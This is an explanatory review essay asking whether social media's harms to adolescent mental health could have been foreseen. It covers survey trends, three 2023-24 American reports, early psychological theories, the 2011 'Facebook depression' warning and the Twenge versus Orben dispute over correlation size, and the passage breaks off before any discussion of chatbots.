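# Could the mental health harms of social media have been foreseen, and what follows for chatbots

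## What went wrong, and what it would mean to have foreseen it

Social media are platforms where people keep profiles, post material and react to other people's posts, usually in a feed that software arranges for each user. In the early 2010s they moved onto smartphones and took up more of teenagers' time. Depression, anxiety and self-harm among adolescents began to rise at about the same time in the United States and many other Western countries. Researchers still disagree about whether the growth in social media use caused that rise, and about how much harm social media do. A separate question is what companies, scientists and officials could have known early on. That question has practical importance again because teenagers now confide in chatbots, and research on those products is still at an early stage.

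Facebook launched in 2004 and had 2.9 billion regular users by the time Galea and Buckley reviewed the field in *Social media and adolescent mental health* (2024). In February 2009 Facebook added the like button, which shows a public count of likes under each post. Instagram, a photo-sharing app, followed in October 2010. Smartphones then made both available all day. A little over a third of American teenagers owned a smartphone in 2012, and by early 2015 about three quarters owned or had access to one.

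Two long-running American surveys show the rise in distress. Every two years the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asks high school students whether they have felt persistently sad or hopeless. The share who said they had rose from 35% in 2011 to 57% in 2021 among girls, and from 21% to 29% among boys, according to *U.S. Teen Girls Experiencing Increased Sadness and Violence* (2023).

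The other survey, from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), counts major depressive episodes, meaning at least two weeks of low mood or lost interest along with other symptoms. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, 8.1% had one in 2009, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi, and 20.8% had one in 2021, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). The two figures are not exactly comparable because the survey's methods changed in between, and 2021 was a pandemic year. By 2025 the figure had fallen to 15.1%, or 3.7 million teenagers (SAMHSA, 2026). The CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) shows that persistent sadness also fell between 2023 and 2025, though it was still more common than in 2015. Any explanation of the rise, whether or not it involves social media, also has to account for the fall.

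Self-harm is harder to trace because SAMHSA did not ask adolescents about self-harm without suicidal intent until 2025, when 11.2% reported it. Its survey therefore has no figure for the years when the trouble started. The apparent trend in teenage suicide also depends on the starting year. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (National Academies, 2024) points out that teenage suicide hit a low in the 1990s and 2000s. A chart that begins then shows a spike, while one that begins in 1970 looks more like a long cycle.

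### The terms of the argument

A direct harm of social media is an injury from a particular event online, such as bullying, an unwanted sexual advance or sextortion. In a sextortion case, a stranger might persuade a fifteen-year-old boy to send an intimate picture and then demand money to keep it private. An indirect harm is a gradual worsening of mental health, such as depression or anxiety, that people attribute to use over time. An example might be a girl who spends two years comparing her body with edited photographs and becomes depressed. The boy's injury can be tied to a date, a message log and a culprit, but there is no such record for the girl's depression. Nobody can say how she would have fared without the app, so researchers have to compare many users like her with many people who use it less.

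In *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough*, Haidt and Rausch (2026), two New York University researchers who are themselves a party to the dispute, separate two questions that public argument tends to confuse. The product safety question is whether ordinary use of a product is reasonably safe for young users. The historical trends question is whether the spread of social media was a major cause of the rise in adolescent mental illness in the 2010s. A trampoline that breaks the arm of one in every thousand children who use it may well be unsafe, even though nobody would notice its effect in the national fracture figures.

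In 2010 a company could have studied whether its product was safe, but it could not have explained a national rise in depression that had hardly begun. Whether someone should have foreseen the harm is therefore mostly a question about product safety, including the safety of ordinary use, which is close to heavy use. Heavy use usually means five or more hours a day, and by Haidt and Rausch's count the average American teenager spends nearly that long on social media, including about two hours on YouTube.

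Most of the dispute is over whether social media use causes depression, meaning that changing use would change depression, or only correlates with it, meaning that the two tend to occur together. Depressed teenagers may spend more time online because they are depressed, in which case the two would correlate but taking the phone away would not cure them. Following the same people for years does not fully solve this problem. The National Academies committee gave the example of a teenager who turns to social media for comfort as soon as she learns that her parents are divorcing, but whose depression may take months to appear. A researcher tracking her would record the heavy use before the depression, even though the divorce caused both.

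Effect size is how large a difference or association is. A study with 100,000 respondents could detect a gap in mood too small for any parent to notice. Small effects can still matter across a population. SAMHSA's figures imply that there are about 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17, so if the share with depression rose by one percentage point, about 250,000 more of them would have it. A small average effect can also combine larger benefits and harms. If social media lifted the mood of half of all teenagers and lowered the mood of the other half by the same amount, the average effect would be zero, but half of them would be worse off. The National Academies committee thought that something like this could explain the small associations in the literature.

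Foreseeing harm requires less evidence than proving it. A warning signal is an observation that should raise the estimated chance of harm enough to justify a test or a precaution. Suppose a school nurse treats four girls for cuts in one month and learns that all four follow the same self-harm accounts. This doesn't prove that the accounts led the girls to cut themselves, since they may have sought out the accounts because they were already doing so. But it gives her good reason to tell someone who can check.

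A harm was foreseeable at a given date if the evidence for it already existed, or if someone could have gathered that evidence with the methods of the time. The second condition is needed because otherwise a company that never looked would always have an excuse. In 2009, Facebook could have withheld the like button from a random tenth of its users and asked all users about their mood six months later. Random assignment and mood questionnaires were both decades old. Such a test might have found no effect, which would also have been useful to know. The depression figures for 2021 are not evidence of what anyone could have known in 2009, however obvious the connection may look in hindsight.

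### Three American reports and their sources

Between May 2023 and April 2024, three American institutions tried to summarize the science on social media and mental health, and they came to different conclusions.

The U.S. Surgeon General's *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023) gave the strongest warning. It acknowledged benefits for some children but reported "ample indicators" of a serious risk to mental health. It said there was not yet enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for the young, and it called for urgent action, including policies to limit children's access. The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on Social Media Use in Adolescence* (2023), written by an expert panel and published the same month, said that using social media is "not inherently beneficial or harmful to young people" and that the effects depend on the child and on what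 the child sees and does online. It recommended adult monitoring in early adolescence, features suited to a user's age and routine screening for problematic use. It also conceded that few findings pointed to causation, partly because technology companies had not shared their data. The association published a second advisory, on particular design features, in April 2024.

The National Academies published their much longer study in December 2023, though the cover has a later date. The committee reviewed the literature and could not conclude that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. It accepted that the platforms can harm some teenagers and help others, and called broad restrictions on access "neither practical nor desirable".

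These positions contradict each other less than they seem to. The U.S. Surgeon General treated social media as a product that should be shown to be safe and has not been. The National Academies committee asked whether research had shown that social media caused population-wide change, and concluded that it had not. Both can be true of the same studies, because a gap in the evidence counts against whichever side has the burden of proof. The two do disagree about policy, and that disagreement depends mainly on the benefits of social media. The committee reasoned that restrictions would be justified if teenagers' experience ranged only from harmful to neutral. But it thought that some teenagers, such as those who are gay or transgender and lack support at home, or those coping with illness or bereavement, may find help online that they cannot get elsewhere.

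Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, checked whether the three groups had read different kinds of research. They collected every journal article that the three institutions cited, 617 after removing duplicates. They then sorted the 355 that were mainly about social media by method and subject, using an AI system to read the abstracts.

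| | U.S. Surgeon General | American Psychological Association | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 pages | 6 and 11 pages | 287 pages |
| Journal articles cited | 64 | 77 | 527 |
| Articles mainly about social media | 49 | 41 | 287 |
| Share of those whose method could support a causal claim | 31% | 17% | 15% |

The three institutions cited broadly similar kinds of study, and the differences in method were not statistically significant after correction. But they cited mostly different articles. Only four articles appeared in all three sets of citations, less than 1% of the total, and another 20 appeared in two. The overlap among all three could not have exceeded about 12%, because the Surgeon General's office cited only 64 articles, but four out of 64 is still very few for a shared core of evidence.

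Little of the research could have settled a causal question, which limits how much anyone can rely on these documents. About 17% of the social media articles used a method that could plausibly settle one, and 82% did not single out any platform.

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski also examined how each group handled its sources. They found the National Academies committee the most open about limits and contrary results, and found some clear errors in the other groups' work. The psychologists' 2024 advisory supported its claim that infinite scroll is especially risky for the young by citing a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that had nothing to do with social media. The Surgeon General's office cited research on online self-harm content to warn that it can make self-harm seem normal, but left out the finding that users of the same platforms also encouraged each other to seek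 treatment. One researcher did most of this reading, and Przybylski's preference for the most cautious document is unsurprising because he has long doubted the larger claims about harm, but anyone can check the errors against the cited sources.

"Consensus" can therefore refer to several things. All three groups agreed that some teenagers come to harm online and that some benefit, and all three wanted better data from the companies. There was no consensus on whether social media explain the rise in depression, and quoting any one of the three documents does not show that there was.

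### Where the researchers stand

Social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who wrote the bestseller *The Anxious Generation* (2024), and Zachary Rausch argue that social media are unsafe for adolescents and helped cause the rise in mental illness among them. They present themselves as the prosecution and ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, whether the charge is more likely true than not. They choose this standard because they think wrongly acquitting social media would do much more harm than wrongly convicting them. A wrong conviction would make children wait until 16 for an account they could safely have had earlier, while a wrong acquittal would leave millions with worse mental health. They also argue that the direct and indirect harms reach so many teenagers that they could plausibly have shifted national rates of mental illness.

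The psychologist Jean Twenge came to a similar view by looking for anything else that changed enough at the right time. "Nothing else really fits the pattern," she said at a seminar that Medical Xpress (2023) covered. She had presented her findings to the National Academies committee and complained that, as far as she knew, its members had ignored all of them.

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is among the best-known critics. In a review for *Nature*, she wrote that science does not support the claim that digital technology has caused an epidemic of mental illness. Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* summarizes the case she made in a recent talk. In studies she has run since 2008, depressed girls use social media more, but use does not seem to predict later depression. She looks for an explanation in the adults around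 children instead, and notes that parental overdose deaths in the United States more than doubled between 2011 and 2021. Przybylski, at Oxford, shares her doubts about how much the evidence shows.

The critics mainly address indirect harm and the historical trend. They do much less to answer the charge about sextortion and sexual predators. Platformer's writer grants that the data on mental health are mixed but faults Odgers for largely leaving such harms out of her talk. Haidt and Rausch say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents suffer direct harms every year. But their claim that children lose little by waiting to use social media is open to the National Academies committee's objection about isolated teenagers.

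Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge who has often worked with Przybylski, has called for better causal tests, and for getting results while a product is still new enough to change. The dispute over the existing experiments shows why better tests are needed. *Governments are pushing teen social media bans*, by Jané and the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, recounts how researchers on both sides spent much of 2024 finding mistakes in each other's analyses of the same trials. Jané, who found some of the mistakes himself, concluded that nobody could yet tell whether cutting back on social media improves teenagers' mental health.

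Courts and governments have acted before the question is settled. In 2026, American juries returned verdicts in cases over harm to young users, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reached a settlement. Platformer lists at least eight countries, including Australia and the United Kingdom, that have adopted or begun preparing limits on children's access, typically for those under 15 or 16.

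## Theories and expert warnings before 2012

Before Instagram existed, psychologists already knew of several ways a product like it might affect teenagers, and some of those ideas were decades old. One line of research suggested that online contact was good for most teenagers, and in 2010 there was better data for this view than for worries about harm.

### Five mechanisms

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people who have no objective measure of how they are doing compare themselves with others, usually people like them. On Facebook a fifteen-year-old sees mostly her classmates, and sees them at their best, because they post pictures of parties rather than evenings at home. Under this theory of social comparison, she may well underrate her own life, particularly if she already doubts herself. Experiments with magazine pictures supported part of the theory. In 2002 Lisa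 Groesz and colleagues pooled 25 studies in which women looked at photographs of very thin models, and found that the women tended to feel worse about their bodies afterwards, with a larger effect among those under 19. However, a brief drop in how someone feels about her body is not the same as depression, and comparison can also encourage people who think they could match the person they admire.

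Displacement means that time online replaces time spent on something else. This harms a teenager who gives up sleep or time with friends, but probably not one who gives up television. The risk should therefore be greatest for heavy users and for anyone who takes a phone to bed. The prediction about sleep has held up best. According to the UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), the National Academies committee found consistent evidence that social media harm sleep.

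A third idea came from B. F. Skinner's experiments with rats and pigeons. He found that they will keep pressing a lever or pecking a key for a very long time if food arrives unpredictably, and that they carry on longer after the food stops than animals that got food every time. Likes and messages also arrive unpredictably, which suggests that people will keep checking for them. Such intermittent rewards should work on adults as well as teenagers. The theory predicts a habit rather than an illness, and the habit would do harm mainly by displacing other things.

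B. J. Fogg, who ran a Stanford University laboratory on what he called persuasive technology, taught people to build such habits on purpose. In his model a person acts when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide, so a designer can get more of a behavior by making it easier and sending a reminder at the right moment. In a 2003 book Fogg discussed the ethics of using these techniques on vulnerable groups such as children, though he did not predict that they would make anyone depressed. In 2007 his students built Facebook apps as coursework and attracted 16 million users in ten weeks, which showed how quickly a few designers could change what millions of people did.

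Adolescents also react more strongly to their peers than adults do. Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg tested this in 2005 with a driving game. Players took more risks when their friends were there, and the difference was larger in teenagers than in adults. If online approval works the same way, getting only three likes on a photograph should bother a thirteen-year-old more than it would bother her mother, and kindness from friends should also do her more good.

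Facebook's like button involved all five mechanisms. A teenager received likes at unpredictable moments, usually from people she knew, and they added to a total her classmates could see. A notification might reach her at midnight. A psychologist at the time could have described all this and worried about it. But any step in that explanation might have been weak, and the theories didn't indicate how large the effect would be.

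Later researchers often failed to separate the mechanisms. Most asked teenagers to estimate their screen time. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* that this estimate could reflect displaced activities, social comparison or a mixture of things.

### The Internet paradox

The best-known early test, *Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998), concerned the internet as a whole. It followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households through their first one to two years online. They came from a group of 93 families to whom the researchers had given a computer and internet access in 1995 or 1996. Software recorded how much each person used the internet, and participants answered questions about their social lives and moods before they started and again in May 1997.

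The people who used the internet more became lonelier and reported more stress and more symptoms of depression. They talked less with their families, and their social circles shrank. The researchers called this a paradox because people were using the internet mainly to communicate, which is normally good for them. *The New York Times* put the study on its front page, but the effects were small. For example, the average circle of nearby friends and acquaintances fell from 24 people to 23.

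This study did not establish that internet use caused harm, although *In Defense of the Internet*, a later article, singled it out as the only one that had. The researchers accounted for how lonely or depressed people were at the start, but they did not assign who would use the internet more, so something else, such as a failing marriage, could have caused both the use and the low mood.

The sample was unusual too. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues noted in their 2001 follow-up, *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, that these families already had strong social ties and that few of their friends and relatives were online yet. The team surveyed the families again in February 1998 and analyzed data from 208 people. Heavier internet use was still associated with more stress, but no longer with family conversation or the size of people's social circles. Depressive symptoms, which had risen with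 internet use in the first period, now fell with it.

The team also recruited people who had recently bought a computer or a television and followed them for a year. Kiesler and colleagues report 446 participants, while the journal version, *Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2002), reports 406. On average, those who used the internet more saw more of their friends and family in person and were in better spirits, though also more stressed. The only activity at home that declined overall was watching television. But with more internet use, outgoing people became less lonely while introverts became lonelier.

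This second study was meant to be a randomized experiment. The researchers offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and gave the others $225 instead. Within six months, 84% of the second group had gone online, against 94% of the first, so the groups differed too little for a useful comparison. A social media company would not have had this problem when testing its own features, because users cannot get a feature elsewhere if the company withholds it from them.

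By 2011 these studies were a poor guide to whether Facebook would harm or help people. Using the internet had made Pittsburgh families slightly lonelier at first and later seemed to do them good, but in both periods the internet had no feeds or likes. The studies did show that a finding about an online product can go out of date in about two years.

### Reasons to expect benefits

In *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents* (2009), Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter, communication researchers at the University of Amsterdam, proposed an explanation for why the harm had faded. In the 1990s, teenagers' friends were mostly offline, so the people teenagers met online were strangers. Ten years later, nearly all their friends were online, and teenagers were talking to them there. Valkenburg and Peter concluded that the condition for negative effects on social ties and well-being "no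 longer exists".

They also proposed a mechanism of their own, in which teenagers, who are often shy, find it easier to confide in friends online because nobody can see their faces. Confiding makes the friendships closer, and close friendships make teenagers happier. About one in three adolescents could confide better online than in person, and boys seemed to gain more from this than girls. One of their studies followed teenagers for a year and found that confiding online led to better friendships.

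Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, had earlier tested this hopeful view against displacement by surveying 1,210 Dutch 10- to 17-year-olds in December 2005. They spent about 15 hours a week on instant messaging, and 91% of them often or always used it to talk to existing friends. Those who messaged more also spent more time with their friends in person, the opposite of what displacement predicts. Those who spent more time with friends tended to have better friendships, and those with better friendships tended to be more satisfied with their lives. Public chatrooms, where they were more likely to meet strangers, brought no such benefit.

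The evidence was weaker than that summary suggests. The three correlations along the chain were 0.16, 0.30 and 0.20, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and multiplying them gives a benefit of about 0.01. Teenagers who messaged more were no more satisfied with their lives overall (the correlation was −0.03). Because the teenagers were surveyed only once, the study could not show whether messaging led to meetings or sociable teenagers did more of both.

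A larger gap in the argument is social comparison. Having all your friends online removes the worry that strangers will displace them, but it makes comparison worse, because a teenager now measures herself against the people on the screen. Valkenburg and Peter listed Facebook next to instant messaging as a way to keep up with friends, but most of their evidence came from messaging, which was mostly private. Their findings may not carry over to a feed where everyone can see how many people liked a photograph.

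They also warned in 2009 that the same loss of inhibition could encourage harassment and cyberbullying. *Online Communication Among Adolescents* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2011) combined opportunities and risks in a single model.

### "Facebook depression"

The most prominent warning came in March 2011, when the American Academy of Pediatrics told doctors that researchers had proposed a new phenomenon called "Facebook depression". Its clinical report, *The Impact of Social Media on Children, Adolescents, and Families* (O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson, 2011), defined this as depression that develops when young people spend a great deal of time on social media and then begin to show the classic symptoms. The definition did not require social media to be the cause, so it would include a girl who used Facebook heavily and became depressed because her father died. *Docs warn about Facebook use and teen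 depression* (Tanner, 2011), an Associated Press story, reported that researchers disagreed about whether "Facebook depression" was a distinct condition or ordinary depression appearing in a new setting.

Four of the passage's six references were to a British newspaper, a student newspaper, a science news site and a site about consumer trends. The other two were to journal articles, and one of those, by the psychologist Joanne Davila and colleagues, contained no data on Facebook.

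Davila (2011) explained on her university web page how this had happened. She and her colleague Lisa Starr had interviewed 83 girls aged about 13 and contacted them again a year later. Girls who talked over their problems a great deal with friends had more symptoms of depression. A journalist asked how this finding might apply to social networking, and the two researchers speculated. The *Daily Telegraph* printed an inaccurate version of the speculation as if it were a result, and other outlets copied it. Davila and Starr wrote to as many outlets as they could to correct the mistake, without success, and two years later the claim reached the nation's pediatricians.

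Davila did have unpublished data on the question. In an interview quoted in *'Facebook depression' claim is research-challenged* (Collier, 2011), she said that depressive symptoms were associated with whether people's relationships on social networks were going badly, not with how often they used the networks. O'Keeffe conceded in the same series of interviews that there did not seem to be any evidence that Facebook would make a normal teenager clinically depressed, and said that it was perhaps making things worse for children who were already struggling. Larry's World, the website of the technology journalist Larry Magid, reported her saying that the condition affected "a small group of kids" and that she had also relied on undocumented clinical observations. None of these qualifications appeared in the clinical report.

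In HuffPost, Magid quoted the psychologist John Grohol, who called the report "shoddy research" that did not distinguish correlation from causation. Magid and Collier were not neutral, because they ran ConnectSafely, an internet safety group that Facebook helped fund. But Davila's complaint was about her own papers, and anyone could check it. In *AAP Releases Clinical Report on the Impact of Social Media on Children*, a summary for family doctors, Hauk (2012) noted that the pediatricians had neither rated their evidence nor described a literature search.

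Journalists also supplied a mechanism, social comparison, that is not in the pediatricians' clinical report. The Week's *'Facebook depression'* attributed to the academy a warning about friend counts and "photos of happy-looking people having great times".

The rest of the report was better. O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson described benefits as well as risks, and they mentioned lost sleep. They supported their claims about direct harm with surveys and journal articles. They called cyberbullying the most common online risk for teenagers and said it could lead to depression and suicide. In 2011 the press mostly covered the badly supported warning about indirect harm, though the report's warning about direct harm was fairly well supported.

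O'Keeffe may still have seen something real in her patients. If pediatricians had recorded how many depressed teenagers mentioned Facebook, and what they said about it, the academy would have had its own evidence and would not have needed to rely on the *Telegraph*.

### Radio, comics, television and video games

Experts had also raised alarms about earlier media. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a four-stage pattern. First, people notice that a new technology is taking up children's time and link it to an existing social problem. Politicians then take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory from the last technology to build on, so they start again with the broad question of whether the new one harms children. Before they have useful results, a newer technology appears and attention shifts to it.

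In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared them to alcoholics. The heavier listeners and viewers were more nervous and slept worse, though nervous children may have been more drawn to the dramas. Few parents worry about radio now, and many would rather their children listened to a radio play than used their phones.

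The warning about comics is the clearest false alarm. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued in 1954 that comics contributed to delinquency, and his work helped to bring in restrictive laws. Decades later the researcher Carol Tilley went through his papers and found that he had changed children's ages, stitched statements together and left out context, according to *Children and social media* (2026), an opinion piece in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio.

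It is harder to judge whether the warnings about television were right. An American task force concluded that violence on television was a major contributor to violent behavior, although earlier research had found that television did not make children more aggressive. People also had the more mundane worry that children would sit indoors for hours. Kiesler and colleagues cite research in which heavy viewers had less social contact and worse physical and psychological health than light viewers. This research mostly compared different people, who may have differed in other ways too, but it gives little reason to dismiss the worry.

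American senators held hearings on violent video games in 1993, and the industry introduced age ratings the next year. Il Foglio points out that youth crime then fell sharply while young people consumed more media. That is good evidence against a large effect on violence but does little to rule out a small one. Orben describes researchers as still divided.

None of the four alarms proved right in the form in which people raised it, but this record is a poor basis for estimating how likely the alarm about Facebook was to be right. Orben does not count how many alarms were right, and her cases are a biased sample because writers on panics choose fears that look foolish now. Doctors were right that smoking would harm children, and nobody calls that a panic. Her account also implies that most of these worries ended because people lost interest, not because anyone showed they were wrong.

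People said that radio was more pervasive than anything before it. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, who directed the Child Study Association of America, wrote that "no locks will keep this intruder out". Those who think social media are different from earlier media often make the same claim about them, and Il Foglio, which mocks most of the current alarm, concedes it.

A stronger reply is that the mechanisms apply to social media in a way they did not apply to comics. Children who bought *Superman* all read the same story, about fictional characters rather than people they knew. On Facebook, a girl could see a party her friends had not invited her to, and they could see how few people had liked her picture. A comics publisher could not tell which page kept a child reading, whereas Facebook could record what each user did and change the product accordingly. These differences were clear by 2009.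 They are a reason not to treat the false alarm over comics as strong evidence about Facebook, but they do not prove harm, since the same features let children talk to their friends, which radio never did.

### What theory could have justified by 2011

In 2011, no one could have predicted from theory whether social media would make the average teenager better or worse off. Teenagers might be harmed by comparing themselves with others and helped by confiding in friends, but neither theory could be used to estimate the size of the effect. A ban on teenage accounts would have had little to support it, and the best survey evidence of the time suggested that it might deprive some teenagers of useful contact with their friends. The American Academy of Pediatrics tended to give advice on screen use that went beyond the evidence. According to Mansfield and colleagues, it recommended no more than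 two hours of screens a day until 2016, when it rewrote the rule after a review found too little evidence for specific limits.

But the theories did point to specific things to check (sleep, public counts of approval and late-night notifications) and specific people to check on (insecure teenagers, introverts and the heaviest users). That was enough warning to justify a randomized trial of the like button, or turning off teenagers' notifications at night by default. Either would have done little harm if the worry had turned out to be wrong. O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson instead addressed their advice to doctors and parents, who could talk to a child about Facebook but could not change it.

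Orben objects to restricting technologies purely as a precaution because this tends to neglect their benefits. She prefers early decisions that people monitor and correct if they turn out badly. Her reason for acting early comes from David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, society has built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. The Pittsburgh researchers had a similar problem on a small scale in 1998, when their comparison group went online within six months.

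## Surveys of teenagers, and studies that follow them over time

Researchers could use theory to suggest which teenagers social media might harm, but they needed data to estimate how many. Researchers in the United States and Britain were already surveying thousands of teenagers for other reasons, and they later used the answers to check whether heavier social media users were more depressed. On average, heavier users were slightly more depressed. Researchers have argued ever since about whether such a small difference matters and whether the social media use or the depression came first.

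### Two teams and the same surveys

*Increases in Depressive Symptoms, Suicide-Related Outcomes, and Suicide Rates Among U.S. Adolescents* (Twenge, Joiner and colleagues, 2018) used about 507,000 American teenagers' answers to two surveys, the CDC's survey of high school students and Monitoring the Future, which the University of Michigan runs every year. The share of girls with many depressive symptoms rose from 17% in 2010 to 26% in 2015, while the share of boys rose from 15% to 16%.

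Teenagers who visited social networking sites almost every day were 13% more likely to have many depressive symptoms than those who visited less often, but the correlation between social media use and symptoms was only 0.05. After researchers adjusted for race, region and family background, the correlation was 0.06 among girls and 0.01 among boys, with the boys' figure too small to distinguish from zero. Sociable teenagers used social media more, as Valkenburg and Peter had found with messaging. Social media use had no detectable link with depression among these teenagers, but it did among those who seldom saw their friends in person.

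The paper's most alarming figure came from the CDC's survey. Of the teenagers who used electronic devices for five or more hours a day, 48% had felt hopeless for weeks or had considered, planned or attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 29% of those who used devices for one hour a day. But the CDC's question about device use included video games and any computer use outside schoolwork, so this gap may have little to do with social media.

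In 2019 Orben and Przybylski published a much less worrying analysis of the same two surveys and a British one, covering 355,358 teenagers in all. Orben explains the method in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis. Anyone who analyzes a survey like Monitoring the Future has to decide which of its 13 questions about mood to use, whether to count television as technology, and whether to adjust for family background. Each choice may be reasonable, but a team that tries several and publishes the most striking result will mislead people, perhaps without meaning to.

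Specification-curve analysis deals with this by running every defensible version of an analysis and reporting all the results. Its inventors, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues, tried it on a paper that claimed hurricanes with women's names kill more people. They ran 1,728 versions, and only a few gave a statistically significant result.

Orben counted 372 defensible versions of the analysis for the CDC's survey and 40,966 for Monitoring the Future. The British survey, the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows children born around the end of 2000, allowed about 604 million, so she ran 20,004 of them. She used the median result as her summary. Then she made 500 artificial copies of each dataset in which technology and well-being had no connection, and none of them gave a median as large as the real one. So the association was probably not due to chance, but technology use explained at most 0.4%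 of the variation in teenagers' well-being.

Orben compared technology use with other things in the same surveys. In the CDC's data, technology use had a slightly stronger association with low well-being than eating potatoes did, and one less than a quarter as strong as being bullied did. In the British data, the association was weaker for technology use than for wearing glasses. She concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify a change in policy.

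The potato comparison is less informative than it sounds. The CDC survey had no separate question about social media, so Orben averaged time on electronic devices with time watching television. The association was −0.071 for devices alone, which still doesn't isolate social media, compared with −0.042 for potatoes.

The two teams largely agree on the numbers and disagree mostly about how to interpret such a small association. In Monitoring the Future, the typical association between social media use and well-being in Orben's analysis was −0.031, close to the 0.05 that Twenge and colleagues found with depression. Orben calculated that the analytic choices of Twenge's team had produced a stronger link than about 88% of the alternatives, but all the results fell within a narrow range.

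### What 0.4% of the variation amounts to

The share of variation that one variable explains in another is the square of their correlation, so 0.4% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004).

Suppose there are 1,000 teenagers, of whom 200 are heavy users and 100 are depressed. If heavy use and depression were unrelated, 20 of the heavy users would be depressed. The correlation between two yes-or-no traits is the excess over that number, as a share of all 1,000 teenagers, divided by √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9), which is 0.12. A correlation of 0.063 therefore means an excess of 0.063 × 0.12 × 1,000, or about 7.6 teenagers. About 28 of the 200 heavy users would then be depressed (14%), compared with 72 of the other 800 (9%), so heavy users would be about 1.5 times as likely to be depressed.

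Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* quotes one of the researchers as saying that device time would be a poor guide to a teenager's well-being. This is correct, since 86% of the heavy users in the example are not depressed. But a company whose heaviest users were depressed 50% more often than everyone else would have good reason to find out why.

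The example also shows why the product safety question and the historical trends question can have different answers. Even if heavy use caused the whole gap, ending heavy use would only reduce depression from 10% to about 9%. Harm of that size would be a serious fault in a product, but it is far too small to account for a rise like the one from 8% to 21% in SAMHSA's figures. Haidt and Rausch reply that comparisons between individuals miss part of the harm, because teenagers without accounts also lose out when their friends stop meeting in person. They may be right, but these surveys can't show whether they are.

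The 0.4% was the highest of Orben's three figures. The typical coefficient in the British survey was −0.032, and a correlation of that size would make heavy users only about 1.25 times as likely to be depressed.

### The blending dispute

Kelly and colleagues (2019) used the same British survey as Orben, but their result sounds far worse. Haidt and Rausch report that among the 10,904 14-year-olds in the study, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys were heavy users.

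Haidt and Rausch say that findings like Orben's look small because they average together things that ought to be separate. Her headline figures combine social media with television and games, depression with general satisfaction, and girls with boys. If the main harm of social media is depression in girls, averaging it with everything else will hide it. Orben's own results support part of this argument. In the British data, the association with well-being was −0.056 for social media, slightly positive for video games and almost zero for owning a computer.

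They make the same complaint about a review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues (2022), who found almost no correlation between social media use and a combined measure of well-being. For depression alone, Haidt and Rausch give the correlation as 0.13. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, an article in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, gives it as 0.12. In the example of 1,000 teenagers, either figure would mean that heavy users were a little over twice as likely to be depressed, which is close to what Kelly and colleagues found.

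Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) objected to the Oxford analysis in *Underestimating digital media harm*, and Orben and Przybylski (2020) replied in the same April issue of the journal. Researchers run a specification curve because, with enough outcomes, technologies and groups to choose from, someone can always find a combination that appears to show harm. The same concern is the case against separating the results by outcome, technology and group.

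Haidt and Twenge didn't pick girls and depression at random, which weakens that objection. Most of the rise in symptoms was among girls, and experiments on body image had given reason to worry about girls long before. In a 2022 article, *Does gender matter?*, other researchers also reported a strong association between social media use and symptoms of depression and anxiety in girls. The association grew steeper at higher levels of use, which a single correlation would understate because it assumes a straight line. Teenagers who used social media more to present themselves had more symptoms, while those who used it more to be sociable had fewer.

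So Haidt and Rausch are right that the 0.4% figure is a poor measure of the link between social media and depression in girls. But separating these out does not show that social media caused the difference. Orben found that the association in the British data shrank from −0.068 to −0.005 when she adjusted for family income, the mother's distress, closeness to parents, dislike of school and similar factors. Perhaps unhappy homes lead to both heavy use and low mood, or perhaps she adjusted for too much. If staying up on his phone makes a boy hate school and fight with his parents, adjusting for dislike of school and closeness to parents removes some of the phone's harm from the estimate.

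### Errors in what teenagers report

Almost all these researchers relied on teenagers' own estimates of their use, which are often wrong. Random errors make a correlation look smaller than it is. If reported hours had a correlation of 0.4 with actual hours, a true correlation of 0.15 between social media use and depression would appear as 0.06, which explains less than a sixth as much of the variation in depression.

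Other errors can create a correlation. A depressed girl may remember her evenings as more wasted than they were and so overstate her hours on social media. Orben found a possible sign of a similar error. Teenagers who used more technology rated their own well-being lower, but the association almost disappeared when parents rated their children's well-being instead. Parents can miss depression, so this does not prove that the teenagers were wrong. Usage records from their phones would have removed much of the doubt about hours, but not about mood.

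### Which came first

The link could also arise because depression leads teenagers to use social media more. Researchers call this reverse causation, and they usually look for it by surveying the same teenagers more than once.

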